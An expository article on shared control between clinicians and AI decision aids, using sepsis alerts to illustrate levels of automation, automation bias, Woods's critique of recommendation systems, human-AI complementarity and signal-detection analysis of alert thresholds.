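# Shared Control Between Humans and AI in Decision Support

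## What it means to share a decision with an AI tool

A decision-support system, or decision aid, is software that informs, recommends, checks or narrows a decision for which a person remains accountable. Doctors, pilots, emergency dispatchers and power grid operators use them. From the 1970s to the 1990s, these systems mostly collected and displayed information, as Cohen, Mancenido and colleagues recount in *Teamness and Trust in AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* (2023). In the 2000s, designers turned to software that recommends a decision, and some current systems can also carry it out.

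Most research on these tools assumes that the software outputs an answer, perhaps with an explanation, and the person accepts it or sets it aside. Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, call this the conventional model and argue that it misses most of the ways in which software can affect an expert's thinking. Cognitive systems engineering, which dates from the early 1980s, instead treats the person and the machine as one joint cognitive system and studies how that system as a whole reaches decisions.

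### A warning of possible sepsis

Sepsis occurs when the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. It affects about 48.9 million people a year and kills about 11 million, according to Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2023), *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*. A patient can die within hours of the first symptoms, but a blood culture, the standard test, takes at least eight hours to give a result.

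Suppose a patient comes to an emergency department with a fever, a fast pulse and some confusion. Software computes a risk score from the patient's electronic record. The score crosses a threshold, and an alert for possible sepsis appears on the clinician's screen. The clinician must decide whether to order more tests, and whether to start antibiotics and intravenous fluids before the results come back. The patient may die if the clinician waits. Treating too readily can also cause harm, since excess fluid can collect in the lungs.

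Hospitals already run software of this kind, with uneven results. The review *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* cites an independent test of the widely deployed Epic Sepsis Model, which flagged only 33% of patients with sepsis and was correct in only 12% of its alerts. In May 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration cleared a competing system from Johns Hopkins University, the Targeted Real-Time Early Warning System. HealthDay's *FDA Approves AI Sepsis Tool That Detects Infection Hours Earlier Than Doctors* (2026) reports the developer's figures of detection two to 48 hours earlier and nearly 20% fewer deaths. In a study of the system across more than 590,000 patient encounters, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when they left it unaddressed. The study did not randomise patients, so some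 of the gap may come from other differences between the two groups.

Randomised studies have mostly measured how quickly patients are treated. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes a trial in a Thai hospital where an alert raised the share of patients who received antibiotics within an hour from 60.1% to 68.4%. In another study, the hospital paired the alert with an automatic message to a pharmacist, and the median wait for antibiotics fell from 3.0 hours to 2.3. A third study, summarised in *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions*, found practically no difference when staff could see a septic-shock alert, with 39.0% of patients meeting the study's main treatment measure in one group and 38.9% in the other. The timing of an alert and the part of the clinician's work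 it reaches must matter as well as the accuracy of the prediction.

### The stages of a decision

A clinician's decision has six stages: gathering data, forming hypotheses about what is wrong, generating treatment options, choosing one, acting on it, and checking the result. Software can take part in any of them.

The ordinary sepsis alert arrives only when a clinician is close to making the diagnosis or has already made it. Zhang and colleagues interviewed six clinicians who had used the Epic software, and all six ignored it. One emergency physician said its alerts came three to four hours after the staff's own diagnoses. Sometimes the alert fired after the doctor had recorded the diagnosis and ordered antibiotics, and hospital policy still required someone to respond to it. With only six participants, recruited through the researchers' own contacts, the study cannot show how common the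 complaint is, but their accounts explain how a correct alert could still be useless.

What these clinicians wanted was help earlier on, above all with which laboratory tests to order. The researchers therefore built a prototype, SepsisLab, that forecasts a patient's risk over the next four hours and shows how uncertain the forecast is. Much of that uncertainty comes from tests that nobody has run yet. SepsisLab fills the gaps with plausible values many times over, recomputes the risk each time, and takes the spread of the answers, $U$, as its measure of uncertainty. For each missing test $i$ it then imagines $K = 500$ possible results, works out the spread $U_{i,k}$ that would remain after each, and averages them:

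$$U_i = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} U_{i,k}$$

The test with the largest expected reduction, $U - U_i$, appears first in a short list. The clinician can select a test to see how its result might narrow the forecast before deciding whether to order it.

In tests on past patient records, the software worked well at choosing which laboratory results to give the model. With all results hidden, the model scored 0.79 on a standard measure of how well it ranks septic patients above others, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It scored 0.89 when the software restored just 9.6% of the results, and 0.90 with all of them. Six clinicians liked the prototype, but they tried it on stored cases, so its effect on real diagnoses is unknown.

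At the next two stages, generating options and choosing among them, software can propose treatments. The model used in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) compares a patient with similar past patients and estimates the risk of death under twelve plans, each a combination of fluids and drugs that raise blood pressure. It can show a doctor the best plan, several good ones, or the ones to avoid.

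Software can also act, for example by summoning a hospital's rapid response team automatically. Nahass and colleagues evaluated an alert that did this, in work that Xi summarises in *Artificial intelligence (AI)-triggered rapid response notifications were associated with lower mortality* (2026). Team call-outs rose and inpatient deaths fell, but this association does not establish that the alerts prevented deaths. Finally, the clinician and the software can each serve as a check on the other. SepsisLab updates its forecast when new results arrive, which may show the clinician that the first hypothesis was wrong, and the clinician can compare the forecast with the patient's condition.

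Experts do not go through these stages in order. According to one well-known account, the recognition-primed decision model, an experienced practitioner recognises a familiar pattern and considers possible plans one at a time. A doctor may have a treatment in mind within seconds and gather data afterwards to test it. The stages still help identify where a tool enters the work, and a tool that enters after the doctor has settled on a plan will have little influence on the decision.

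### Authority, responsibility and three forms of control

Authority is the practical power to make or overturn a decision, and responsibility is being answerable for its outcome. In the sepsis case the clinician is responsible, but the software can acquire some authority without anyone quite intending it. A clinician interviewed by Zhang and colleagues said that nurses have to acknowledge each alert or silence it for 15 or 30 minutes, after which it fires again. The software could not order drugs, but the hospital had given it some control over how staff spent their time.

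Authority can be arranged in three main ways.

In **supervisory control**, the machine acts or proposes, and the person monitors and may intervene. A typical sepsis alert works this way. The software proposes a diagnosis, and the clinician confirms or dismisses it. It is still supervisory control if the software places the orders itself, as long as the clinician is watching and can cancel them.

In **traded control**, the human and the machine take turns, each in full control of its own cases or periods. A hospital might let the software order a first set of blood tests for every patient above a certain score, without anyone's approval, and leave every later decision to the clinician. The automatic call to the rapid response team is close to this, since the software places the call on its own and the team that arrives makes the medical decisions.

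In shared control, a human and a machine both influence the same decision while it is being formed. When a clinician using SepsisLab suspects an infection, the software ranks the tests that would confirm it or rule it out. The clinician orders two of them, and the results change both the software's forecast and the clinician's opinion. Either might have reached a different decision alone.

The distinction between shared and traded control goes back to *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a report on remotely operated underwater machines. Sheridan and Verplank wrote that under shared control "both human and computer are active at the same time", whereas under traded control they are active at different times. Engineers have since tended to use "shared control" more narrowly. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Cimolino and Graham, 2022) reserves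 the term for systems that a person and an AI steer through the same controls, which excludes a phone that only suggests a destination. *A Topology of Shared Control Systems* (Abbink, Carlson and colleagues, 2018) also excludes decision-support systems, because they help a person perceive a situation but do not act on it.

The wider sense is more useful for decisions made over minutes or hours, and it keeps the central idea. Abbink and colleagues themselves describe human and robot as jointly arriving at "a plan, decision, or control action". They also say that each party should be able to perceive how the other is shaping its intentions, without having to wait for the outcome. This condition applies well to a hospital, where an alert that appears three hours after the doctor has begun treatment would not meet it.

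Trading control is sometimes the better choice because it frees the person to attend to something else. This holds only if the machine can reliably detect when it needs help and hand over early enough for the person to act, and sepsis often leaves little time for that.

### The patient's part

In medicine, "shared decision-making" normally means that a clinician and a patient decide together. The clinician explains the options and their likely results, the patient explains what matters most, and they agree on a plan. When they also use an AI tool, the clinician may have to explain its estimate without being able to interpret it fully. The tool's output can also reflect a value judgement that nobody has discussed. For example, the treatment model in the experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues ranks plans by the risk of dying in hospital. A patient who cares more about avoiding lasting disability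 might rank the same plans differently, but the list would not show this. Sepsis complicates this further because many patients are too ill to take part and relatives have to speak for them.

### Levels of automation

Engineers have long used scales to describe how work is divided between people and machines. The best-known scale, from Sheridan and Verplank's report, has ten levels. The table applies that scale to the sepsis case.

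| Level | What the machine does | In the sepsis case |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help | The clinician works from the chart alone |
| 2 | Offers a full set of alternatives | The software lists every treatment plan |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | It lists two or three plans |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends a single plan |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the person approves | It places the orders after the clinician's click |
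| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | It places the orders in ten minutes unless the clinician cancels |
| 7 | Acts, then informs the person | It places the orders and sends a notice |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked | It places the orders and keeps a log |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it decides to | It sends a notice only for some orders |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts alone | No clinician can intervene |

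In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) distinguished four functions that can be automated (acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying it out) and proposed that designers choose a level of automation for each. For example, a sepsis system could gather data almost unaided, automate much of the analysis, and leave the choice of treatment to the doctor.

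These scales capture some important differences. For instance, the default changes from level 5 to level 6, where the treatment goes ahead if a distracted clinician does nothing. But the levels measure how much the machine does, and they include almost nothing about how the human and the machine work together.

In the sepsis-treatment experiment, Sivaraman and colleagues gave 228 critical care physicians six difficult cases and showed each physician one of three kinds of advice: a single recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Lists to consider and lists to avoid would both be at around level 3 on the scale, but physicians used them quite differently. They moved towards the listed plans when given options to consider, whether the advice was good or bad. Lists of options to avoid changed their decisions little, except that physicians rejected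 good treatments when the software wrongly warned against them.

The single recommendation sits higher on the scale, and the researchers had reason to expect more over-reliance from it. It did best of the three. Physicians who saw it chose an optimal treatment in 56.3% of decisions, against 42.9% for those who saw options to avoid. Following the recommendation every time would have produced only 31.8%. Many of these physicians had neither accepted the advice nor rejected it: when it was poor, they tended to pick a neighbouring plan, with a little more fluid, say, or a lower dose. The scale has a place for approving a suggestion and a place for vetoing one, but none for improving it. (The result is no triumph for the software, either. Unaided physicians chose optimally 47.1% of the time, and none of the three formats beat that by a statistically significant margin.)

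A single scale also wrongly implies that more automation means less human control. SepsisLab automates hundreds of calculations that no doctor would attempt, yet it leaves the whole decision to the doctor. The scale doesn't show who supervises whom, either. In some of the powered wheelchairs that Cimolino and Graham surveyed, the software supervises and corrects the person's steering, while in a partly automated car the driver supervises the software.

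Parasuraman and colleagues recognised part of the problem when they wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity." But their framework may not predict those changes. In a reply to Kaber, a fellow human-factors researcher, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models of this type may not describe how operators behave in complex systems.

### Automation bias and brittleness

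Automation bias is the habit of accepting machine advice, or the absence of an alert, without enough checking. For example, a clinician might start treatment on a false alarm without examining the patient. Relaxing because no alert has appeared may be more dangerous. The Epic model caught only a third of sepsis cases in its independent test, and at that rate two in three septic patients would set off no alarm. In a military example from Cohen and colleagues, American personnel failed to veto automated engagements by the Patriot missile system that killed British and American pilots. People also make the opposite mistake of ignoring a correct warning, and frequent false alarms encourage this.

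Brittleness is a machine's tendency to fail in situations its designers did not anticipate. Abbink and colleagues write that this is difficult for operators because the limits within which a machine works as intended can shift quickly and without warning. The sepsis-treatment model shows a mild form of brittleness. On the records of 6,928 patients from outside its training data, its recommendations had a higher estimated value than the treatment doctors had given. The advantage disappeared among patients with abnormal readings in several organ systems, and among those whose workable treatments varied widely. Severe illness alone did not have this effect, so the model's weakness seems to be complex cases.

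Those are also the patients doctors most want help with. A clinician who has seen the software perform well on many ordinary infections has good reason to trust it on the next patient, who may also have heart failure and damaged kidneys.

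## The human and the machine as one cognitive system

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, whose 1983 paper founded cognitive systems engineering, argued that the quality of a decision depends on how well the person and the machine work together, as well as on how good each one is. If a clinician follows bad advice from software, an investigator taking this approach would examine how the two worked together instead of blaming one or the other.

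The idea of treating human and machine as one cognitive system grew out of nuclear power. During the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, operators could not work out what was happening inside their reactor. Sanderson (2017) recounts in *Understanding Cognitive Work* that after the accident, Hollnagel and colleagues at the Risø laboratory in Denmark studied event reports, interviews and simulator recordings to learn how operators think. One of those colleagues, the engineer Jens Rasmussen, saw that automation was moving operators from running the plant to supervising the machines that ran it. According to *Engineering ‘Cognitive Systems’*, an essay on the field's origins, he worried that situations would eventually arise that the machines' designers had not foreseen, and that operators would have to diagnose them and improvise.

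### What makes a system cognitive

*Cognitive Technologies* (Woods, 1985) defines a cognitive system as one that pursues goals and uses knowledge about itself and its surroundings to monitor, plan and change what it does. Such a system responds to incoming data, as when a clinician notices a fever, but it also acts on its own expectations, as when a clinician suspects an infection and looks for its source.

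In an earlier description, Hollnagel and Woods also said that a cognitive system can adapt and can view a problem in more than one way. They had no doubt that people are cognitive systems, or that a person and a machine together are one. They were less sure about machines alone, so the theory never required the machine to be intelligent.

A human and a machine working together form a joint cognitive system. Hollnagel and Woods defined the term very broadly in their 2005 book. Sanderson reports that they counted as a cognitive system anything capable of "anti-entropic behavior", which roughly means keeping things in order against disturbance. A joint cognitive system combines one such system with another, or with an object or rule that it uses in its work. Examples include a clinician with sepsis software, a clinician with a paper chart and a treatment protocol, and a whole emergency department.

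Woods also argued that nobody can understand such a system by studying its parts separately, because the people, their tools and the demands of the work all shape one another. Researchers should therefore watch qualified practitioners do realistic work with the tools they would actually use. By this standard, testing a sepsis model on stored records evaluates only one component of the system, not what will happen when a tired doctor with eleven other patients sees the output.

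### Control

Hollnagel and Woods judge a joint cognitive system by whether it stays in control, meaning that it can keep events moving towards its goals despite disturbances. Control depends on having a workable understanding of the situation, acting on it, and revising it as results come in. The system must also do this fast enough to keep up with events. If a patient deteriorates every ten minutes and the team needs twenty to interpret each change, the team has lost control even if its reasoning is sound.

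Control comes in degrees, and Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model distinguishes four modes of control by how far people plan ahead and how much they react.

| Mode | How people choose the next action | In the sepsis case |
|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | Almost at random | The patient collapses and staff try one thing after another |
| Opportunistic | By whatever stands out at the moment, or by habit | Staff respond to each alarm as it sounds |
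| Tactical | By a known procedure, looking a short way ahead | The team works through the hospital's sepsis protocol |
| Strategic | By longer-term goals, with time to weigh side effects | The team plans fluids around the patient's heart failure |

The modes describe the joint system, so a decision aid can move that system to a higher or lower mode. An alert that repeats every 15 minutes could push a nurse towards the opportunistic mode, while SepsisLab's four-hour forecast should leave some time for planning.

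In *Testing Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model*, Stanton put teams in charge of a simulated energy distribution system and found that observers could reliably sort the teams' behaviour into the four modes. The teams also moved through the modes in the order Hollnagel had predicted. In *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues (2026) found that desirable performance by airline crews was associated with the tactical and strategic modes. It is unclear which caused the other, since a crew that is already coping well has more time to plan.

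### Woods's case against the machine expert

Woods's 1985 article is the classic argument against recommendation aids, the conventional tools that propose an answer for the user to accept or reject. Woods imagined a computer consultant of the kind many laboratories were then building. The user starts a session and enters the data the software prompts for, and the software returns a solution. The user may be able to request an explanation before acting on the solution or overriding it.

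The designers of such a system aim to build a machine expert, and they count it a success if its answers are "usually" correct. But the machine cannot examine a patient or administer a drug. Its designers could automate those tasks too, but they typically leave them to the user, who then has to gather data for the machine and filter out its bad answers. Woods described the human as becoming the interface between the machine and its environment.

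The machine therefore controls the interaction, since the software determines which facts matter and when the inquiry is over. Studies of earlier computer systems had found that such control could harm both the users and the performance of the whole system. But when users resisted, designers tended to blame the users. Woods cites one proposal to let physicians type in the facts they considered important, even if the program made no use of them. He saw users' reluctance as more often a symptom of a bad division of work.

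A diagnostic program usually produces a list of possible diagnoses with a score for each, and the user must decide what to do with it. The most likely diagnosis isn't always the one to act on, since a 30% chance of sepsis may call for treatment sooner than a 60% chance of a passing virus. In many programs of the time, the scores supported only a ranking, but the screen displayed them as if the differences between them were meaningful. A user who saw scores of 80 and 40 might wrongly conclude that one condition was twice as likely as the other.

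The user is still responsible for the outcome and in principle has the authority to override the machine, but Woods doubted that this authority was usable. Users whose only practical options are to accept or reject the machine's output tend to do one of two things. Some always reject it, finding or inventing reasons to think the machine unreliable. Others stop exercising judgement because the penalty for wrongly overriding the computer is too high. Woods called this the **responsibility-authority double bind**. Referral to a human specialist usually avoids it, because the referring doctor generally hands over both the authority to decide and the responsibility for the decision.

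Woods, Johannesen and colleagues (1994), in *Behind Human Error*, later listed the ways a practitioner in this position can turn out to be wrong: rejecting correct advice, following mistaken advice, or rightly distrusting the advice but then failing to solve the problem unaided. In each case, investigators who know the outcome can find fault with what the practitioner did.

The same bind can arise without a computer. *Behind Human Error* describes a nuclear power plant, studied by Hirschhorn, whose managers ordered staff to follow every written procedure to the letter. The procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradicted one another. Workers would be at fault if they departed from a procedure or if they followed one that proved inadequate. Waiting for permission to deviate slowed the plant. The workers coped by developing a covert system of work, which one of them described as "doing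 what the boss wanted, not what he said".

Woods replied that almost nothing was known about how well people filter another decision-maker's answers, or how much expertise it takes, so it was unclear whether a competent user could escape the bind by catching the machine's mistakes. Sorkin and Woods modelled this filtering as a signal-detection problem, like picking out a faint tone from noise. A good explanation might help, but Woods had seen commercial developers hesitate to provide one. Some feared that competitors could reconstruct the product from its explanations, and others that technicians who learned too much from them would leave and set up in competition.

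One natural way to filter is to solve the problem independently and compare answers. Woods called this a **redundant** design, by analogy with engineers who install two identical pumps in case one fails. In a **diverse** design, the person and the machine contribute different things. For example, a clinician might propose a treatment while the software looks for drug interactions. Woods accepted that redundancy may suit problems caused by inconsistency or lapses of memory. But it duplicates the work and offers little protection against mistakes that both parties are prone to make. When the two answers differ, the user still faces the double bind.

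Woods concluded that the pair is unlikely to do better than the machine alone and may do worse. The proper standard is that the human and the machine together outperform the better of the two alone, which researchers now call complementarity. The article illustrates the failure with a complaint from integrated circuit designers. A program lays out a chip but leaves five wires for the engineer to connect. The engineer doesn't know why the program put anything where it did, so he or she has to rethink the whole layout.

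### What good advisers do

Woods proposed instead that software should help people while they work towards a decision. Some of the evidence for this came from Alty and Coombs's study of face-to-face consultations with human advisers at a university computing service. In the unsatisfactory consultations, the advisers controlled the conversation. They asked for particular facts, thought the matter over and announced a solution with little explanation of how they had reached it. The solution usually fixed a problem, but often not the one the user had come in with.

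The better consultations tended to involve an experienced user with a job to do and a specialist in the local system. They shared control of the conversation, and each ventured outside their own field to work out which facts mattered and what the problem was. Woods inferred that a good adviser must be able to answer questions such as what would happen if the user tried a certain step, what side effects it would have, and what must be true before it can work.

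The inference is plausible, but the comparison is confounded. The users in the successful consultations already knew a fair amount about computers, which may explain some of the success. They also had time to talk, and no lives were at stake.

The lesson for designers was to find out what goes wrong in the existing work before building anything. Studies of operators had found that people often fix on an early explanation and stop considering others, struggle to reason about what would have happened otherwise, and fail to find the right data at the right moment. A program that offers its own diagnosis unprompted might make people more likely to fix on an early explanation. Woods recommended critiquing aids, which comment on a plan the person has already made, and graphical displays that make the important relationships in a problem easy to see.

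### Technicians and an expert system

Two years later, in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*, Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied people using a system of the kind Woods had criticised. Technicians with different amounts of experience used an expert system to diagnose faults of varying difficulty in electromechanical equipment. The software requested a test or an observation, the technician carried it out and entered the result, and this continued until the software reached a diagnosis. Its designers had assumed that it could solve the problem if someone supplied the right data.

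Ordinary complications disrupted this arrangement. Sometimes the instructions left out details that the technician had to fill in. Sometimes a technician misread a request or entered something incorrectly, and somebody had to notice the mistake and recover from it. In other cases, the equipment was in an unusual condition or had a fault that the software did not cover. Woods and colleagues, looking back on the study in *Behind Human Error*, call this kind of cooperation very brittle when such complications arise.

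The technicians also differed in how they used the software. The designers had given them the role of data gatherer, and some did little more than carry out the software's requests. More active technicians formed their own ideas about the fault, considered whether each request made sense, and stepped in when the software went off course. They did better than the passive technicians, who were more likely to follow the software into unproductive lines of investigation.

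This supports Woods's argument, but the evidence comes from a single expert system and from a team that included Woods. The researchers also did not assign technicians to be active or passive, so the active ones may already have been better at diagnosis. If so, telling a novice to be more active would achieve little.

Other work also suggests that people need to understand a plan to rescue it when it fails. *Behind Human Error* describes two typical kinds of mistake that nuclear operators made when using paper instructions in real and simulated emergencies. They kept following the instructions after circumstances had changed, or they saw that the instructions no longer fitted but adapted them badly, for instance by missing a side effect. When Smith and Goodman asked people to assemble an electrical circuit, those who were given only the steps made more errors than those who also learned what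 the parts were for.

### Does the theory predict anything?

A definition that covers a clinician with a computer, a clinician with a notepad and an entire hospital rules out very little. The claim that the performance of the whole emerges from relations among the parts is also compatible with almost any result.

Hoffman and Woods, two of the field's leaders, asked in *Toward a Theory of Complex and Cognitive Systems* (2005) whether the nine principles they and their colleagues had proposed were just "cute mnemonics" or cautionary tales. They accepted that the principles were tips for designers but insisted that they were also something more. Woods usually answers that every design is a hypothesis about how a tool will change people's thinking, and that trying out the design can show that the hypothesis is wrong. Sanderson cites Vicente, who started from the theory that operators handle unforeseen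 disturbances better when a display represents the plant's purposes and physical workings. Vicente then built two displays for the same heating process, only one of which followed the theory, so that operators' performance could count for or against it.

The sepsis-treatment experiment by Sivaraman and colleagues happens to test two of Woods's claims. Woods held that the arrangement of person and machine critically influences how well they perform together, and the experiment supports this, since physicians chose better with some formats of advice than with others. But the single recommendation, the format Woods most distrusted, did best, and many physicians adjusted the dose instead of simply accepting or rejecting it. Woods was thinking mainly of diagnosis, where there is often no sensible midpoint between two answers. When a treatment can be adjusted by degrees, the user may have more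 real authority than Woods's 1985 analysis allowed.

Another criticism is that the theory's insights often stay in academic journals and have been slow to reach the people who build technology, as Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025) acknowledge in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*. They reviewed 120 articles and condensed them into fourteen rules of thumb, which they revised after two rounds of trials with practitioners. In the first round, eight practitioners applied an early version to five designs, and in the second, thirteen practitioners each assessed two technologies.

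Some of the rules are specific. Jalaeian and colleagues recommend pop-up messages and simple categories for situations with little complexity or uncertainty, and continuous graphs that are always visible for situations with a lot of both. By that rule, the standard sepsis alert is the wrong kind of display, since sepsis is uncertain and changes by the hour. Another rule is to show data in context. A marathon runner's resting heart rate may set off a hospital alarm all night, and a display that included the patient's normal rate would make clear that the threshold was at fault. The trials showed how practitioners understood and applied the rules, but did not measure whether products that follow them lead to better decisions, which is the evidence the theory most needs.

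### Teammate, tool or copilot

*No AI Is an Island* (Johnson and Vera, 2019) argues that a person and a machine working as one system should be called a team. It also argues that the more intelligent a machine is, the more it needs collaborative skills, and that this need should guide which abilities developers build. On this view, a very capable diagnostic program is unfinished if it cannot indicate what it is working on or adjust to what the clinician is doing.

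The same idea appeared much earlier in *Beyond Intelligent Interfaces* (1992), which compared software to a human partner, who must be both knowledgeable and able to communicate to be much help. It proposed "cooperative problem-solving", in which the user takes a far more active part than the expert systems of the time allowed.

Recent versions of the theory go further and describe the machine as a second mind. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) presents a framework by Xu in which a human and an AI are two "cognitive agents" who collaborate under human leadership. *Toward Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction* (2026) calls them partners of equal cognitive standing, who share an awareness of the situation, trust each other and make decisions together, while the human keeps the final say. Equal standing is in some tension with human leadership, unless "equal" means only that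 both contribute to the thinking. But Woods's objection was that a final say can exist on paper and be unusable in practice, and giving the machine a higher status does not fix that.

Some people prefer to call AI a tool rather than a teammate because software cannot make commitments or answer for breaking them. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman has long argued that designers should aim for powerful tools under human control. Fred Hebert raises a practical objection in his essay *The Gap Through Which We Praise the Machine* (2025). He observes that AI agents that write software often demand more attention than a tool does but are built to look like colleagues, which makes them "both unwieldy tools and lousy teammates". He concludes that developers should either make these agents behave like proper teammates or give them the form of a tool.

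The term "copilot" has a milder form of the same problem. A human copilot holds a licence, can fly the aircraft alone and shares the blame for a crash. Users may therefore expect the software to notice a mistake and warn them, but many products with that name do not do so reliably.

In 1985, Woods made a more modest comparison, likening the computer to a member of staff who supplies information, with the human problem-solver in charge and responsible for managing the quality of that information. This seems the most useful of the images for high-stakes work, because it keeps the idea of collaboration and makes clear who is accountable for the result. The choice of image matters less, though, than whether each party can tell what the other is doing and whether the person can change the course of the decision before it is too late, both of which a designer can investigate.

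### From expert systems to current models

The programs Woods had in mind ran on rules that engineers wrote by hand after interviewing specialists. Current models learn from data, and some can discuss a case in ordinary language. Parts of the 1985 argument no longer hold for them.

The claim about data gathering has weakened most, because sepsis software reads the electronic record itself and nobody has to type in answers to its questions. But the user still supplies whatever the record lacks, which may include the laboratory test that would settle whether the patient has sepsis.

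With language models, users can choose whether the machine controls the interaction. A clinician can ask what would happen if the patient received less fluid, or which findings don't fit the favoured diagnosis. Woods thought a good adviser should be able to answer questions much like these, and no expert system of the time could handle them nearly as freely. The clinician can also paste in the notes and ask for the diagnosis, which puts the model in the same consultant role as the old expert systems. A hospital that buys such a model still has to decide which kind of use to encourage.

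Filtering has probably become harder. An expert system could display the rules that led to its conclusion, whereas a model's explanation may not match the computation that produced its answer. Users also get less practice spotting errors when there are fewer of them, and the errors that remain may be in the most difficult cases, as they seem to be for the sepsis-treatment model. Hebert's essay suggests that active use still matters, since people who succeed with coding agents do a lot of work to make up for the software's shortcomings, much as the active technicians did in 1987.

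The double bind has changed least, because it comes from how institutions assign blame and has little to do with how the software works. It may get worse as models improve, because overriding a program that is right 99% of the time is harder to defend than overriding one that is right 70% of the time, even when the clinician has good grounds.

Woods believed that designers nearly always underrate their users, and that the person and the machine have partial, overlapping expertise that can add up to more than either has alone. The assumption of partial expertise was safe for a rule-based program in 1985, but better models make it less safe. If a model matches a clinician's knowledge of sepsis and interprets each result at least as well, the clinician's contribution depends on information the software cannot get, such as how the patient looks, the family's account of the past two days, and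 answers to further questions. If the software has all of that information too, a clinician who still filters its answers could easily make them worse.

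## When human and AI together do better than either alone

Researchers can measure whether a clinician improves the software's answers or makes them worse. They need to know how the person does alone, how the AI does alone, and how the two do together on the same kind of case. Complementarity means that the pair beats the better of the two alone:

$$P_{\text{together}} > \max(P_{\text{human}},\ P_{\text{AI}})$$

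Here $P$ is performance on an agreed measure, such as the share of correct diagnoses. Augmentation is weaker and requires only that the person does better with the AI than without it. An experiment that never tests the AI alone can show augmentation but not complementarity.

AI advice can improve people's decisions even when the AI alone would do better. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues in which participants classified pictures of birds and picked out fake hotel reviews. The AI advising them was right 73% of the time on both tasks. On the birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI, which is complementarity. On the reviews, they scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score.

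Augmentation is a reasonable standard when a person has to make the decision for legal or ethical reasons. The AI's solo score is still useful in these cases, because comparing it with the team's score shows how many correct answers are lost by having a person decide.

### What the pair needs

The first requirement for a human and an AI to do better together than either does alone is that they make different mistakes. Suppose a clinician and a program each judge whether 100 patients have sepsis, and the clinician is wrong about 20 of them and the program about 15. If the clinician also makes all 15 of the program's mistakes, no way of choosing between their answers can get more than 85 right. If they share only five mistakes, at least one of them is right about 95 patients.

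When a clinician and a program make different errors, it is usually because one has information the other lacks. The clinician can see how the patient looks, for example, and the program can compare a slow drift in laboratory values with thousands of earlier records. If both rely on the same chart and weigh it in much the same way, they will tend to make the same mistakes.

The pair also needs a way to tell whose judgement to use in a given case, which is often the hardest part. In the example with five shared mistakes, the two disagree on 25 patients. The program is right on 15 of these and the clinician on 10. Settling the disagreements by coin toss would give 82 or 83 correct answers out of 100 on average, which is worse than the program alone. To beat the program, the clinician has to settle more than 15 of them correctly, which requires some idea of when the program tends to fail.

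Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task may also be good at judging when to trust advice about it, while people who can barely do the task have little basis for judging. This would explain the results for the birds and the hotel reviews, but the experiment did not test it.

### Where to set an alarm

Signal detection theory is one way to analyse a person and a machine working in sequence. It separates how well an observer can distinguish two conditions from how readily the observer reports one of them. Parasuraman, Masalonis and Hancock (2000) point out in *Fuzzy signal detection theory* that the same measures can describe a human, a machine or both together.

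Imagine that sepsis software gives each patient a score. Septic patients score higher on average, but the two groups overlap. **Sensitivity**, written $d'$, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. (Doctors use the same word for the share of sick patients that a test detects, which is a different quantity.) The **response threshold**, $c$, is the score above which the software raises an alert. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, then

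$$H = \Phi(d' - c), \qquad F = \Phi(-c)$$

where $H$ is the share of septic patients who trigger an alert, $F$ is the share of other patients who do, and $\Phi(z)$ is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$. Lowering the threshold catches more septic patients and also produces more false alarms. Only a better detector, with a larger $d'$, can improve one rate without worsening the other.

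Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, added a person as a second stage after an automated detector. The detector alerts the person, who examines the data and confirms or dismisses the alert. Like the detector, the person has a sensitivity and a threshold, and the two use partly overlapping evidence. Designers normally set the detector's threshold to give the detector alone the best balance of detections and false alarms. Sorkin and Woods showed that this setting is not the best for the two stages together, because the person's performance depends on what the detector sends and how much other work the person has.

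Take an invented hospital with 1,000 patients, 50 of whom have sepsis, and two possible alerts.

| | Cautious alert | Eager alert |
|---|---|---|
| Septic patients flagged | 40 of 50 (80%) | 45 of 50 (90%) |
| Other patients flagged | 95 of 950 (10%) | 285 of 950 (30%) |
| Total alerts | 135 | 330 |
| Share of alerts that are true | 30% | 14% |
| True alerts the clinician recognises | 90% | 70% |
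| Septic patients caught | 36 | About 31 |

In this example, the hospital catches fewer septic patients with the more sensitive alert because the extra alerts overload the clinician. A buyer worried about missed cases might prefer this alert, since it misses five septic patients instead of ten, but it also produces more than twice as many alerts. If each takes five minutes to check, the work grows from about 11 hours to more than 27. The overload cuts the clinician's recognition of true alerts from 90% to 70%, which outweighs the benefit of five more detections.

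The result depends on the size of that drop. The eager alert comes out ahead if clinicians still recognise more than 80% of its true alerts, which a well-staffed ward might manage. The example also assumes that nobody discovers sepsis without an alert. (On the formula above, the eager alert has a $d'$ of about 1.8 and the cautious one about 2.1, so it is also a slightly poorer detector. But it flags more septic patients all the same, and the loss occurs at the second stage.)

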